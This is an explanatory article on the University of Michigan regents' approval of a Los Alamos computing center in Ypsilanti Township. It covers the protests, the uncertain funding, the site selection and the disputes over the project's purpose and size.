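# The protest against the University of Michigan's computing center in Ypsilanti Township

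## What happened on 19 November 2026?

On Thursday 19 November 2026 the University of Michigan's governing board voted 7–1 to go ahead with construction of a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township. The township has about 55,000 people and lies southeast of the public research university's main campus in Ann Arbor. The university's partner in the project is Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in New Mexico that designs and maintains nuclear weapons and does other research. A few hours after the vote, nearly 400 people met at nearby Eastern Michigan University to oppose the project, and the township's attorney vowed to use every legal means to stop it.

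### The parties, and what they call the project

The university's governing board has eight regents. Voters across Michigan elect them, two at each general election, so the township's residents can vote for regents but have little influence on the result. The township has its own government, separate from that of the City of Ypsilanti, which it surrounds. Brenda Stumbo is the township's supervisor, its senior elected official, and Doug Winters is its attorney.

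A Michigan township normally uses zoning, its local rules on land use, to decide what owners may build and where. Giella (2026) explains in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the university is not bound by those rules and pays no property tax. The township board had formally opposed the center, but the regents were free to ignore it.

Los Alamos works under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. The laboratory would use about 90 percent of the center and the university about 10 percent. Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project for the university, confirmed that split at a town hall in September, according to Truthout's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research*. When a student journalist asked in January whether the laboratory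 would use its share of the center for nuclear weapons research, its deputy director, J. Patrick Fitch, replied, "The short answer is yes." *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026) reports the exchange. It was published by the World Socialist Web Site, which openly opposes the project.

The two sides disagree even about what to call the project. In 2024 the partners announced an "AI research facility", according to *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (Gault, 2026). The university now calls it a "research computing center" for high-performance computing, which links thousands of processors to work on one very large calculation, such as a simulation of the climate or of a nuclear reaction. Most opponents call it a "data center". WXYZ's *Residents and officials push back on $1.25B University of Michigan data center plan* quotes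 Stumbo as saying in July, "It walks like a duck, quacks like a duck, it's a duck." Ceccio insists, in an interview that the University of Michigan published, that it is not a commercial data center and would need less than a tenth of the energy that many of those use.

The two sides can both be right, because they are partly addressing different things. The university bases its distinction on the size of the place and the kind of work it would do. Stumbo's point is that the neighbors would get a large building full of computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling.

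The university expects the center to draw 50 megawatts of electricity at first and perhaps 100 when complete. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a building uses electricity, not the total over a month or a year. Jay Coghlan, who directs the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said in a WEMU interview, *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear arms race* (2026), that 100 megawatts is not especially big for a data center but is enough for a small city.

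### The vote

The regents' motion lets the university seek bids and approve construction contracts, according to WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing center*. The regents authorized up to $785 million for construction. The whole project is estimated to cost $1.25 billion, including $450 million for a first phase. Allnutt (2026), in *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*, leads with the construction figure and other reporters lead with the project total, but they are describing the same decision. The university plans to start building late in 2027 and to open the center in the fall of 2031.

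Domenico Grasso, then the university's president, compared its present computing capacity to a rotary-dial phone in an age of smartphones and argued that without the center Michigan risks losing its place among the country's top research institutions, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). (The station discloses that the university holds its broadcast license.) Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the university, made a more concrete argument, quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*. Hollon's laboratory studies only brain tumors. Hollon told the regents that it can't extend the work to other cancers because it lacks computing power, not ideas, data or talent.

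That argument has merit, but it justifies only about a tenth of the center, since the university's share of a 100-megawatt site would be about 10 megawatts. Gault reports that a biochemistry sophomore made much the same objection to the board before the vote, adding that the university already has three data centers for research. To justify the other nine tenths, the university must also argue that having Los Alamos in the building benefits Michigan. At the September town hall, Ceccio said that the collaboration serves the university's own research and teaching. On a press call on the day of the vote, Ceccio said that Los Alamos would "help us defray the cost", though without putting in capital at the start. How good a deal this is for the university depends on agreements that it and the laboratory have not yet signed.

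Regent Denise Ilitch voted yes for a different reason, calling the project an investment in the community but conceding that some people there "may not feel it now". An electrician who lives in the township and represents the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) agreed, telling the board that the work would bring more than 300 local jobs for the union's members. The electrician first called the project a data center, then apologized and used a more official-sounding name. A library worker who had come to talk about how the university treats its staff cited the project as an example of contempt for consent.

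Paul Brown cast the only no vote. Brown's objection was narrower than that of most protesters, and was not to supercomputers or to Los Alamos. "We can find a community that will consent," WEMU quotes Brown as saying, after noting residents' worries about the local environment and the power grid. In August, Brown had asked the university to pause the project until it had talked with the people the project would affect, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *University of Michigan Regent calls for pause of proposed data center*. Brown would apparently accept the same center in a place that wanted it, though many of the people outside the meeting would not.

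### The rally and the panel

The regents met in the Ruthven Building in Ann Arbor while a crowd rallied outside. World Socialist Web Site puts the crowd at roughly 200 students, graduate workers and residents. They may not all have come because of the computing center. University unions were negotiating their labor contracts, and WEMU's *U-M grad union workers rally, opposing Ypsi Township project and current labor contracts* says both issues caused the anger. The only organizer the station quotes, Natalie Chen of the graduate workers' union, talked about the value that workers create for the university and not about nuclear weapons. So 200 is better read as an upper limit on the number who came to protest against the center. Organized labor was also divided over the center, since the IBEW's representative spoke in favor of it inside.

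Township officials had arranged an evening panel discussion at Eastern Michigan University devoted to the project. On the morning of the vote, *Ypsi Township to hold panel discussion at EMU on U-M/Los Alamos project* (Meerschaert, 2026) predicted a big crowd. Nearly 400 people came, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center*. The township had scheduled the event well before the regents voted, so people had not gathered in response to the result, but the vote had taken place only a few hours earlier and set the tone of the meeting.

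Coghlan, one of the speakers, shares the township's concerns about water and electricity but told Gault that the project matters more as the clearest example so far of AI and nuclear weapons coming together. Stumbo was angrier and more focused on the township. In CBS News' *University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data center*, the supervisor said the university's leaders "lied from the very beginning" and promised that the township would keep fighting.

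Residents had quite different reasons for opposing the center. Marilyn Moser told CBS News that the site was too close to a school and to older people, and that the university had plenty of room in Ann Arbor. Cory Lakatos, a father of four who lives near the site, told Truthout that as a Catholic he finds the potential of nuclear weapons to kill innocent people appalling, and does not want to live beside research on them. The university could address Moser's concerns by moving the center, or perhaps by designing it well, but it could address Lakatos's objection only by dropping the weapons work.

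It seems safe to say that opposition in the township is widespread, given the elected officials' stance, the yard signs and the attendance at the meeting. Its exact extent is unknown, because officials called the meeting to oppose the project and the 400 people who came were less than 1% of the population. Several residents told Truthout that it would be hard to find a single supporter, but they were exaggerating. The electrician at the regents' meeting supported the project, and another resident had spoken in favor of it at the township's meeting in July.

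Most of the next week's headlines came from Winters's vow to challenge the decision. The attorney told Michigan Public that the township had given authority to pursue "all legal means" against the center, and that the decision "won't go unchallenged". According to the station's headline, the township says it will sue, which is more than the story itself reports. Winters told WEMU about some possible legal arguments, including a challenge to the zoning exemption on the ground that most of the center is for Los Alamos.

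### The remark about democracy

One of Winters's remarks at the panel has circulated in more than one version. WEMU reports it as a series of questions. Winters asked for the going rate for clean air, then asked, "What price are you putting on for democracy?" Two more questions followed, about sacred ancestral land and about environmental justice and racism. The stray "for" suggests that this is unedited live speech.

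The other version began with *We don't want your community benefits* (Allnutt, 2026), a story in Planet Detroit, a local environmental news site. Planetizen, a news site for urban planners, then summarized the story in *A price cannot be put on democracy* (2026). In the summary, Winters, the attorney, declares that "a price cannot be put on environmental justice, clean air, and democracy" instead of asking a question. Planetizen's headline shortens the quote further, to democracy alone, and credits it to "local leaders", although the text attributes it only to Winters.

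Winters may have said both things that evening. Or, since the two lists overlap so heavily, one reporter may have written down the questions and another condensed them into the statement they imply. WEMU's wording is safer to quote. The headline's is the least safe, because it puts in quotation marks a sentence that neither account attributes to anyone in quite that form.

In either version of the remark, Winters was clearly turning down the $5 million over five years that Grasso had just promised for community projects in the Ypsilanti area. Winters had made the same point at the township's meeting in July, four months before the regents voted, saying "Our community is not for sale," according to WXYZ.

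### After the vote

C. Cybele Raver, previously provost of Vanderbilt University, succeeded Grasso as president and began a five-year term on Tuesday 1 December, according to CBS News' *Michigan says new president will make hiring AD, assessing football program top priorities*. Grasso had become interim president after Santa Ono left in 2025, then briefly held the full post, according to CBS Sports' *New Michigan president evaluating Kyle Whittingham, football program*. The center lost its most prominent advocate less than two weeks after the regents approved it, but the change of president does not cancel their approval.

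Some opponents think the coming change in the board's membership explains the timing of the vote. Courtney Brady, a resident, complained to CBS News that the regents had "rushed this vote before the new regents get in", and Regent Jordan Acker voted yes at Acker's last meeting. But an election fills only two of the board's eight seats, so the new members could not by themselves have overturned a majority of seven to one.

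The coming change of governor is more promising for the township. Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson has said that she supports a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan. The area already has a narrower one, since the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority voted in April to refuse water and sewer service to data centers for 12 months. Winters expects a statewide moratorium to pass and to cover the university's project, whatever the university calls it. Stumbo had wanted the regents to delay their decision until Benson took office in January.

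## What would be built, and who would pay?

The University of Michigan's regents approved two computing facilities and an electrical substation on the Textile Road site, 144 acres beside the Huron River. Los Alamos would use the larger facility, at 240,000 square feet, for work that includes classified research. The smaller one, at about 50,000 square feet, would be for the university's researchers and students and their partners, who would publish their findings. The university gives these details on its project page. It would pay for the substation, which DTE Energy, the area's regulated electric utility, would use only to power the center.

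### Size and timetable

Together the two facilities come to 290,000 square feet, or "almost 300,000" in Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research*. After the vote, however, FOX 2 Detroit's *UM approves $1.25B supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township* put the building at about 150,000. The likeliest explanation is that 150,000 is the size of the $450 million first phase. It is about half the total, and the center would open at 50 megawatts, half of its planned maximum. (WEMU reports the same number as an area of land, which must be a slip, since 150,000 square feet is less than four acres.)

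The first phase seems to have room for a couple of very large computers. In January, Fitch, the deputy director of Los Alamos, described two computers that would together need 55 megawatts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026). The university expects the center to reach 100 megawatts several years after it opens.

In December 2024 the plan was to start putting up the buildings in 2026 and have everything running by 2030, according to the Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer's *Governor Whitmer Announces More Than 600 New Jobs, $1.5 Billion in Investment* (2024). The university's project page still gives 2030 as the year of first operations, but the plan sent to the regents was to open in the fall of 2031. The delay is longer than one year because the 2024 date was for full operation, and the center would now open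 at half power. If the "several years" needed to reach full power means three or four, the university would not finish until the mid-2030s.

### The 90–10 division

Ceccio confirmed the 90–10 split at the September town hall in answer to Andy Melichar, a local opponent who has been collecting public records about the project. Truthout reports that Melichar said the figure came from the operating agreement, and that the moderator seemed to reject the premise before Ceccio accepted it.

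Melichar accuses the university of "medical-washing", meaning that it talks about cancer to avoid talking about weapons. The split was not a secret, though. A Detroit News story from December 2024, republished as Government Technology's *State Board Approves $100M for U-M Supercomputing Lab*, gave 100 megawatts for Los Alamos and 10 for the university. (The university now gives 100 as the maximum for the whole site, so its own share would be about 10 either way.)

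Melichar does have a point about emphasis. The university's project page gives the floor area of each facility but not its share of the computing, which makes the university's part look bigger because it would have 17 percent of the space but only about 10 percent of the capacity. Coghlan, the watchdog group's director, understated the university's share of the floor space in the interview with WEMU, saying that Los Alamos would get ten times as much as the university in both capacity and floor space. That ratio is right for capacity, but for floor space it is less than five to one.

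The university would also have little say over the larger part. Rohde (2026), a historian at the university's school of public policy and a critic of the partnership, reports in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs* that officials admit the university will most likely not know what Los Alamos is doing there. That admission is hard to reconcile with the university's description of the center, in *U-M evaluating sites for high-performance computing facility to advance public research*, as "a public research facility operated by public institutions", because the public would not see most of the research. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Truthout that universities have long worked with the weapons agencies, but that this project is unusual in how much of the work could be classified.

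### The funding plan

The university's published plan divides the $1.25 billion like this:

| Source of the money | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, as a direct contribution | $300 million | 24% |
| The university, as a direct contribution | $220 million | 18% |
| Financing that the university would arrange | $630 million | 50% |
| The State of Michigan, as a grant | $100 million | 8% |

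Los Alamos's contribution is in doubt. In an early account of the project, the University of Michigan (2025) wrote that Los Alamos "will directly contribute $300 million", and the university's project page still attributes the contribution to an agreement between the two. But on 8 October 2026 Grasso told Debbie Dingell, who represents the area in Congress, that the laboratory "has made no commitment of funds". According to Truthout, Grasso added that Los Alamos had contributed "indirect" funds to the design, without naming an amount.

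The partners have signed a memorandum of understanding, Giella reports, which usually records what the parties intend without binding them to pay. A spokesperson for Los Alamos said that any activity would need a separate agreement on terms and funding, and that the classified center "is not currently in the out years' NNSA budget profile". The "out years" are the years after the coming budget, for which a federal agency makes preliminary spending plans. Congress has not provided the money, and the NNSA, which would request it, has not yet included it in those plans.

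In December 2024, the governor's office announced that Los Alamos had chosen Ypsilanti Township. Legislative staff were more guarded the same day. Cleary (2024), in *Legislative Transfer Package 2025-3*, told Michigan's House Appropriations Committee only that "it is anticipated" that Los Alamos would use the second facility. The Senate Fiscal Agency's *FY 2024-25 Legislative Transfer Package* (2024) describes the facility as "intended to be used by" Los Alamos.

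### How much is uncertain, and who bears the risk?

At least $300 million of the money, or 24 percent, is uncertain. The true share is probably much larger, because the university would "facilitate" another $630 million. The word suggests loans that someone else would help repay, most likely Los Alamos. FOX 2 Detroit calls the laboratory a tenant, and Ceccio said on the day of the vote that it would help with the cost but not put in capital at the start. If the laboratory's rent is supposed to repay the loans, $930 million, or 74 percent of the total, depends on a tenant that has not signed.

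The 2024 figures support that reading. According to Government Technology, the state's $100 million would go toward building the university's facility, and Los Alamos would pay $685 million to build its own. The $685 million is more than twice the laboratory's direct contribution, so the rest would have had to come another way, perhaps over time. The two sums total $785 million, exactly what the regents authorized for construction in November 2026. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the regents have authorized the university to spend $685 million that Los Alamos was originally going to pay.

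Even the remaining $320 million is not fully guaranteed. The state's grant is for "up to" $100 million, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Strategic Site Readiness Program* (2025), and the university must meet performance conditions to collect it. Opponents are also trying to get the state to take it back.

If Los Alamos does not come, the university, which leads the project and would sign the construction contracts, would bear most of the loss. A realistic bad outcome is that it builds the first phase and then has no tenant. That would cost it about $350 million after the state's grant, less whatever it recovered by using the space or renting it out. To build the whole center without federal money, it would have to find $1.15 billion, but it would surely stop before that.

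The university is responsible for $850 million, counting both its own contribution and the financing. Rohde compares this with the $699 million of its own money that the university spent on research in fiscal 2025, and concludes that its support for Los Alamos would "dwarf" its investment in all its other research. This is an overstatement, because the $699 million is one year's spending, while the university would spend the $850 million once, over several years, and would borrow most of it. Some of the $850 million may also go to the university's own facility. Even so, the university would be taking a very large financial risk on one tenant.

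The university has some reason to expect that the laboratory will commit to the center. Charlie Nakhleh, who runs weapons physics at Los Alamos, said in 2024 that the laboratory was "maxed out" at its present location, and Rohde agrees that it is running out of space and water for computing there. The White House has asked for a 12 percent increase in NNSA's budget for fiscal 2027, and Congress has several years to appropriate the money before the center would open. But state officials said in 2024 that Los Alamos had also considered expanding in New Mexico, so it may have an alternative. The university doesn't plan to start building until late 2027, and the obvious precaution would be to sign an agreement with the laboratory before then.

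If the federal facility were empty, the university would have a strong reason to look for another customer. Winters, the township's attorney, complained in August that no deed restriction limits what the university can do with the land later, according to CBS News' *University of Michigan chooses Ypsilanti Township site for research computing and data*. Winters was worried about nuclear manufacturing, which the university has ruled out, but a commercial tenant seems a more plausible concern.

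### Is it a data center?

If the university took a commercial tenant, it could hardly deny that it had built a data center. The term is reasonable even for the planned use, because a research supercomputer and a commercial AI data center both consist of rows of cabinets full of processors, with fast connections between them, a heavy electricity supply and cooling equipment. They also share suppliers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the chip company NVIDIA are to build two new supercomputers at Los Alamos in New Mexico, which will run both traditional simulations and AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI*.

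The university points out that it would cool the chips directly, which it says is 10–15 percent more efficient than the air cooling often found in data centers. But commercial AI centers use direct cooling too. The university has acknowledged that the center resembles a commercial data center but argues that its purpose is different. It also used to apply the term "data center" more freely. The university's *North Campus Support Facility* (2011), a request for the regents' approval, proposed a building to meet demand for "research computing and data storage" and called it a data center.

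The planned center would differ from a commercial data center in who uses the machines and why. A commercial operator rents computing to businesses, or runs services such as streaming and online shopping for millions of customers. At the planned center, scientists from many fields could propose projects for the university's part of the facility. "Research data center" would be a fair description, but neither supporters nor opponents use it. The choice of words could have legal consequences, since Winters is counting on a moratorium on data centers to cover this one.

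The university's comparison of energy use is weaker than its argument about purpose. The university says on its project page, without qualification, that the center will use "less than one-tenth the energy of commercial data centers". For a 100-megawatt center, this is true only in comparison with data centers that draw more than 1,000 megawatts. Ceccio was more careful in a February interview in The University Record, *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, comparing the center with "many" commercial ones and saying that these "often" use well over 1,000 megawatts.

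Sites of that size exist, but they can't be typical. Coghlan told WEMU that the United States has built or will build about 1,500 data centers. If each drew 1,000 megawatts, they would need about three times as much electricity as the whole country now uses. The one-tenth claim is therefore true only in comparison with the largest sites, not with an ordinary commercial one. Even when the center opens, at 50 megawatts, it would use a tenth as much as a 500-megawatt site, which is still very large. Township officials were right to be skeptical of the claim, as they told CBS News in August that they were.

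### The research case

The university's best example is an AI tool that examines brain tumor tissue during surgery. The university says the tool has cut the rate of residual cancer tissue from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25. This impressive result is good evidence that computing helps surgeons, but the university achieved it with the computers it already has, so it is weak evidence of a computing shortage. The main public evidence of a shortage is testimony such as the neurosurgeon Todd Hollon's to the regents.

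In the other examples, researchers simulate thousands of molecular interactions at once to pick out promising drugs, and estimate the stiffness of a patient's arteries within an hour of a scan. Some are working on ways to train AI models with less energy. Ceccio adds street-level flood forecasts. All are sensible uses for a bigger computer, but the university does not say on its project page how much computing any of them needs.

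The page also doesn't give the university's current computing power, so readers can't work out from it how much the university's tenth of the center would add. Grasso's comparison with a rotary-dial phone suggests a huge improvement but isn't a measurement. If an advanced AI processor needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the university could run about 5,000 of them on its ten megawatts. Commercial AI companies use far more than that, but it would be a lot for one university.

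The university could perhaps have gotten those ten megawatts without Los Alamos. By the 2024 figures, its own facility would cost about $100 million to build, perhaps not including the computers. But the state offered that money for a joint project that promised federal jobs, and might not have offered it for a facility for the university alone. Ceccio also argues that the university gains from having the laboratory's experts close by, because they are at the "bleeding edge" of the field.

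There is good evidence that Los Alamos and the University of Michigan work well together. They have published nearly 2,000 joint papers, and Los Alamos manages $40 million of research contracts with the university. About 60 of the laboratory's scientists worked with roughly 25 faculty members and 40 students and postdoctoral researchers at a joint meeting this fall, according to The University Record's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). But they did all this without a shared computing center, so it is unclear how much more they would do with one.

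Rohde thinks closer ties could do harm, and draws on the university's history. From 1946 the university ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a mostly classified military research center at an airport about 15 miles from downtown Ann Arbor. In the 1950s a committee of science and engineering professors could not agree on "any basic justification" for the university's part in the weapons research there, but decided the money was too good to give up and recommended closer links with the faculty instead. The university then offered professors grants from a battlefield surveillance contract, and psychologists and even philosophers changed their work to fit.

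The Willow Run grants are an example of military money changing what academics study, but it is less clear that this would happen again. Those grants came out of a military contract, whereas the university would control its own part of the new center and its researchers could publish freely. However, university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts at Willow Run, and apparently nobody at the university would do the same for Los Alamos.

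### The jobs

The university expects about 300 union construction jobs, more than 200 permanent research positions and 30 to 50 technical support roles. Regent Sarah Hubbard called the project an investment in "Michigan research and Michigan jobs", according to WXYZ's *U-M regents approve supercomputing facility in Ypsilanti Township despite community opposition*. The governor's office said in 2024 that the research positions would pay nearly $200,000 a year. The state's grant comes to about $500,000 per research position.

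It is not clear how many of those people would work in the township. Ceccio told The University Record that Los Alamos would open a satellite campus in Ann Arbor and fill 200 new jobs without moving staff from New Mexico. The Senate Fiscal Agency described the positions as federal laboratory jobs. If that description is right, they are no more certain than the laboratory's $300 million, and the state could end up with only the construction work and a few dozen technician jobs.

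Supporters also hope the center will draw other employers, and have called it an "economic development magnet". In a letter published by her office, Rep. Debbie Dingell asked which start-ups or high-tech businesses had expressed interest in Ypsilanti Township because of the center.

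## How was the site chosen?

The university first chose Textile Road in October 2024, when the regents agreed to buy 20 acres there before the public had heard of the project. Township officials later asked the university to build at Willow Run instead. The university studied that idea for about a year, then chose Textile Road again on 11 August 2026. By then the township did not want the center at either site.

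### How 20 acres became 144

The university began working with Los Alamos on advanced computing in May 2024. According to the University of Michigan's published timeline, it then looked at several places in Washtenaw County, which includes both Ann Arbor and the township, until January 2025. But it was buying land before the search ended. In October 2024 the chief financial officer, Chatas (2024), asked the regents to spend $1.5 million on 10221 Textile Road "to construct a future computing center". In a companion request, Chatas (2024) asked for $1,155,000 to buy a smaller parcel at 6630 Rawsonville Road.

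The center was to be built on Textile Road and its electrical substation on Rawsonville Road, where DTE had found six suitable acres. When the university announced the project that December, it still planned to fit both computing facilities on the 20 acres, Government Technology reported. A memo to the state board that approved the $100 million grant also listed the site as 20 acres.

Early in 2025 the university found that the Rawsonville Road land would not work for a substation. Grasso (2026) told Dingell this in a letter of 10 July, which the director of Los Alamos also signed, but did not say what was wrong with the land. The university turned to a railroad's property next to its 20 acres, and in June 2025 the regents authorized it to buy another 124 acres. The university now plans to build the center on the railroad's land and the substation on the original 20 acres.

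| Land | Regents' approval | Size | Price | Planned use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10221 Textile Road | October 2024 | 20 acres | $1.5 million | Substation |
| 6630 Rawsonville Road | October 2024 | 6 acres | $1.155 million (apparently never paid) | None |
| 10455 and 10635 Textile Road | June 2025 | 124 acres | $5.2 million | Computing center |

The price of the largest parcel was $65,000 for each acre the university could build on, according to *10455 and 10635 Textile Road, Ypsilanti Township, Michigan* (Chatas, 2025). If it could have built on every acre, the university would have paid $8.1 million, the maximum that WXYZ reported. It paid $5.2 million when the sale closed in March 2026, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*, so the two sides must have agreed on 80 developable acres. All the Textile Road land cost $6.7 million, about half a percent of the project's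 budget.

Dingell asked why the project had grown, and Grasso answered that only the land had. This is believable, because the budget, jobs and electricity demand are much the same as in December 2024, and 290,000 square feet is less than seven acres of floor. But the loss of a six-acre substation site doesn't explain why the university needed 124 more acres. Grasso's letter also cites flexibility in placing the electrical equipment and room to keep the center away from parks and natural features. Perhaps the railroad also preferred to sell everything at once.

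The extra land mattered to the township even if the building stayed the same size. Stumbo described the land in the first plan as flat. The second plan included what the township calls over 100 acres of untouched land along the Huron River.

### What the university was looking for

The university says any site needed a main electrical transmission line nearby, a municipal water system with enough capacity, sewers and data lines. It also needed enough land for the building, an on-site substation, and natural features with a buffer around them. The university looked first at its own property in Ann Arbor and says none of it had the necessary infrastructure. It rejected the former Concordia campus for the same reason, citing in particular its lack of high-voltage transmission.

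This is the university's answer to residents like Marilyn Moser, who think it has plenty of room in Ann Arbor. By this account, the university has enough space there but lacks the power lines. That is plausible for a center that would use as much electricity as a small city, but outsiders can't easily check it. The project page doesn't list the other properties the university considered, or give an estimate of what it would have cost to connect one of them to the grid. The university was clearly willing to accept some new equipment, since it is paying for a substation at Textile Road.

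The requirement for an on-site substation also seems to have been added after the first site was chosen. The 2024 plan put the substation on a separate parcel, so the 20 acres that the regents approved that October would not have met the requirement.

### The case for and against Willow Run

Ford developed a bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941, and General Motors later used it to make vehicle transmissions. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a court made a trust responsible for the pollution. The American Center for Mobility, which tests self-driving and connected vehicles, now operates on the land.

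On 19 August 2025 the township board unanimously adopted Resolution 2025-23, which asked the university to build there. Ypsilanti Township's *Information on Proposed Data Center* gives the board's reasoning. The former factory property has more than 300 acres available, so the university had no need to build on natural land by the river. The township also objected that the substation would stand 500 feet from low- and moderate-income housing. (Willow Run has neighbors of its own, in the West Willow district, where pollution is already well above average according to Michigan Public (2026).)

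The contamination is serious. EGLE's *RACER Willow Run (Ypsilanti, Washtenaw County)* (2019), a record kept by the state's environment department, gives test results for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Of 44 groundwater samples from 2018 and 2019, 23 reached or exceeded the state's limit of 70 parts per trillion for two of those chemicals combined. Water in a drain that collects polluted groundwater had about six times the limit. The department did not find that any drinking water wells were at risk. Legal restrictions on the property forbid moving soil or putting up a building without the department's approval, so building there is possible but slow and difficult.

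In August 2026 the university called Willow Run "impractical", citing the requirements for redeveloping polluted land and complex real estate issues. It said the contamination is stable if undisturbed, but that construction could spread it. That is a reasonable objection to digging foundations for a very large building, but it was not new. The state had published its test results seven years earlier, and the university had already reviewed Willow Run once, in 2024.

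Willow Run met the basic criteria. In March, The University Record's *Site selection for supercomputing center ongoing as U-M purchases parcel* (2026) reported that both sites met the technical and infrastructure requirements. Grasso told Dingell the same thing in July, a month before the university turned Willow Run down.

The university also says that making Willow Run viable would have needed "a level of local governmental partnership and support that ultimately was not achievable", but it doesn't say what help it wanted. In January, Stumbo had complained to Planet Detroit that the university was shutting the township out of the negotiations over Willow Run. A university spokesperson replied that only the parties to a possible land deal normally take part. The university was in a weak position to complain about the lack of a partnership after keeping the township out. Still, by August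 it was right about the lack of support, because the township board had formally withdrawn its own proposal in March.

The University of Michigan most likely did study Willow Run properly in its second review, but would have needed a very good reason to move there. In 2025, when the review was only starting, it was already describing the 124 acres as land that "better meets the needs of the project". Buying that land in the middle of the review also looks bad. The University Record described the purchase as a way to keep Textile Road available, whereas the regents had authorized it "to construct a future computing center". On the other hand, $5.2 million is not an extravagant price for keeping an option open on a $1.25 billion project. The decision also took more than six months, although in January Chris Kolb, the university's vice president for government relations, had expected it within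 weeks.

### Why the township turned against both sites

In February 2026 township leaders still told the regents they preferred Willow Run. On 31 March the township board unanimously adopted Resolution 2026-05, which declared "strong and unequivocal opposition" to a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township. The resolution replaced the earlier position, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (2026).

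The board's resolution gave the laboratory's nuclear weapons research as its reason and called the center a "Tier 1" high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries. If that is the danger, moving the center elsewhere in the township, including to Willow Run, would do little to reduce it. The "Tier 1" label is the township's own, however. Grasso told Dingell that no state or federal agency had classified the center that way, and traced the term to the resolution and the township attorney's letters.

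The township had known from the start that Los Alamos was involved, so the weapons research alone doesn't explain why the board changed its mind when it did. In January the laboratory's deputy director confirmed that it would use the center for weapons research. On 18 March Kolb texted Stumbo that the university had completed its purchase of the 124 acres, and the board met in special session 13 days later. The purchase probably convinced some members that there was little point in offering the university another site, although the resolution gives the weapons research as the reason.

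The new position was simpler to defend, but the board could no longer say that it was offering the university a solution, as it could while it backed Willow Run. The university could then cite the township's refusal as one of its reasons for choosing Textile Road. This may not have changed the result, because the university already leaned firmly toward Textile Road.

The university said on 3 April that the resolution did not affect its plans. Its timeline shows it studying Willow Run until July "at Ypsilanti Township's request", even though the board had dropped that request by the beginning of April. Grasso still attributed the study to Stumbo's urging in his letter.

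### The warehouse that the township approved

When the University of Michigan announced its choice, it pointed out that the township had already zoned the land for light industry, according to Eastern Michigan University's student newspaper, The Eastern Echo (2026). On its project page, the University of Michigan adds that township officials had approved a large Amazon distribution center on the same property.

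On 8 February 2022 the township's planning commission unanimously gave at least provisional approval to a 183,000-square-foot depot at 10635 Textile Road, where delivery vans would pick up packages. Ypsilanti Township's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2022) call the development "Project Yoga" and never mention Amazon. The depot would have run day and night all year, with 570 to 770 workers and 941 parking spaces for the vans and their drivers. The developer planned to cut down about 1,500 of some 2,500 trees surveyed, replant 242 and pay into a tree fund for the rest.

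This weakens the township's environmental argument. Four years before officials objected to destroying untouched land, the commission had accepted a busy industrial building and the loss of most of those trees. The university is also surely right that its center would bring less traffic, since it expects about 250 permanent workers and no fleet of vans.

Its other comparison, that the center would have a "substantially smaller footprint", depends on what one counts. The center would have more floor space than the depot, but the depot and its parking lots would have covered about 38 acres. The university says it will preserve about 80 percent of the 124 acres, which leaves about 25 to build on. The substation would take up part of another 20 acres, so the two projects might use similar amounts of land.

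The approval doesn't show that the township would have accepted any industrial project on the site. The commission had approved only a preliminary plan, and the developer still needed a final review and a signed agreement with the township. The developer had already shrunk the building from 220,000 square feet and removed 241 parking spaces, and the commission then added conditions, including wiring for electric vans. The university's zoning exemption lets it avoid this kind of bargaining. The owner of a private warehouse would also normally pay property tax, and the commissioners were not voting on nuclear weapons research.

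### What did township officials know?

In a letter to Dingell, Grasso (2025) rejected the charge that the university had not met with the township. Grasso wrote that university representatives had held "numerous meetings and briefings" with the supervisor, trustees and lawyers since November 2024, and had discussed the township's preference for Willow Run.

Supervisor Stumbo had given a very different account in an email to a resident on 26 June 2025, which Planet Detroit obtained. "I do not trust U of M," Stumbo wrote, complaining that the university had misled the township in a first video call about 26 acres and had called again only before announcing the purchase of over 100 more. Planet Detroit reported that Stumbo had not expected the second purchase and had "no information" about the center's size. The director of the local water utility said at the time that the utility had received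 only partial plans.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Twenty-six acres is what the regents had approved in October 2024, with 20 for the center and six for the substation. If Grasso is right that the substation site failed only in early 2025, the university described its plan accurately in that first call. Stumbo's complaint about the following months is stronger. The university knew early in 2025 that it needed different land, yet the purchase that June surprised her. Residents could not have learned about Los Alamos or the substation from the request to the regents, because its text mentions neither.

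Even by the university's own dates, the regents approved the first purchases a month before the university began meeting with the township, so township officials had no part in the original choice of Textile Road. Gardner (2026) reported in Bridge Michigan that officials learned of the final decision in August 2026 by text message, moments before the public announcement. Stumbo called the university's conduct "one lie after another". The documents support a complaint about late and incomplete information better than an accusation of lying.

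### What residents were able to ask

The university held its first open house on 9 September 2025, on its North Campus in Ann Arbor. Anyone could register, but the university intended the event mainly for its own community, as Grasso later told Dingell. He agreed that future meetings for residents should take place in the township.

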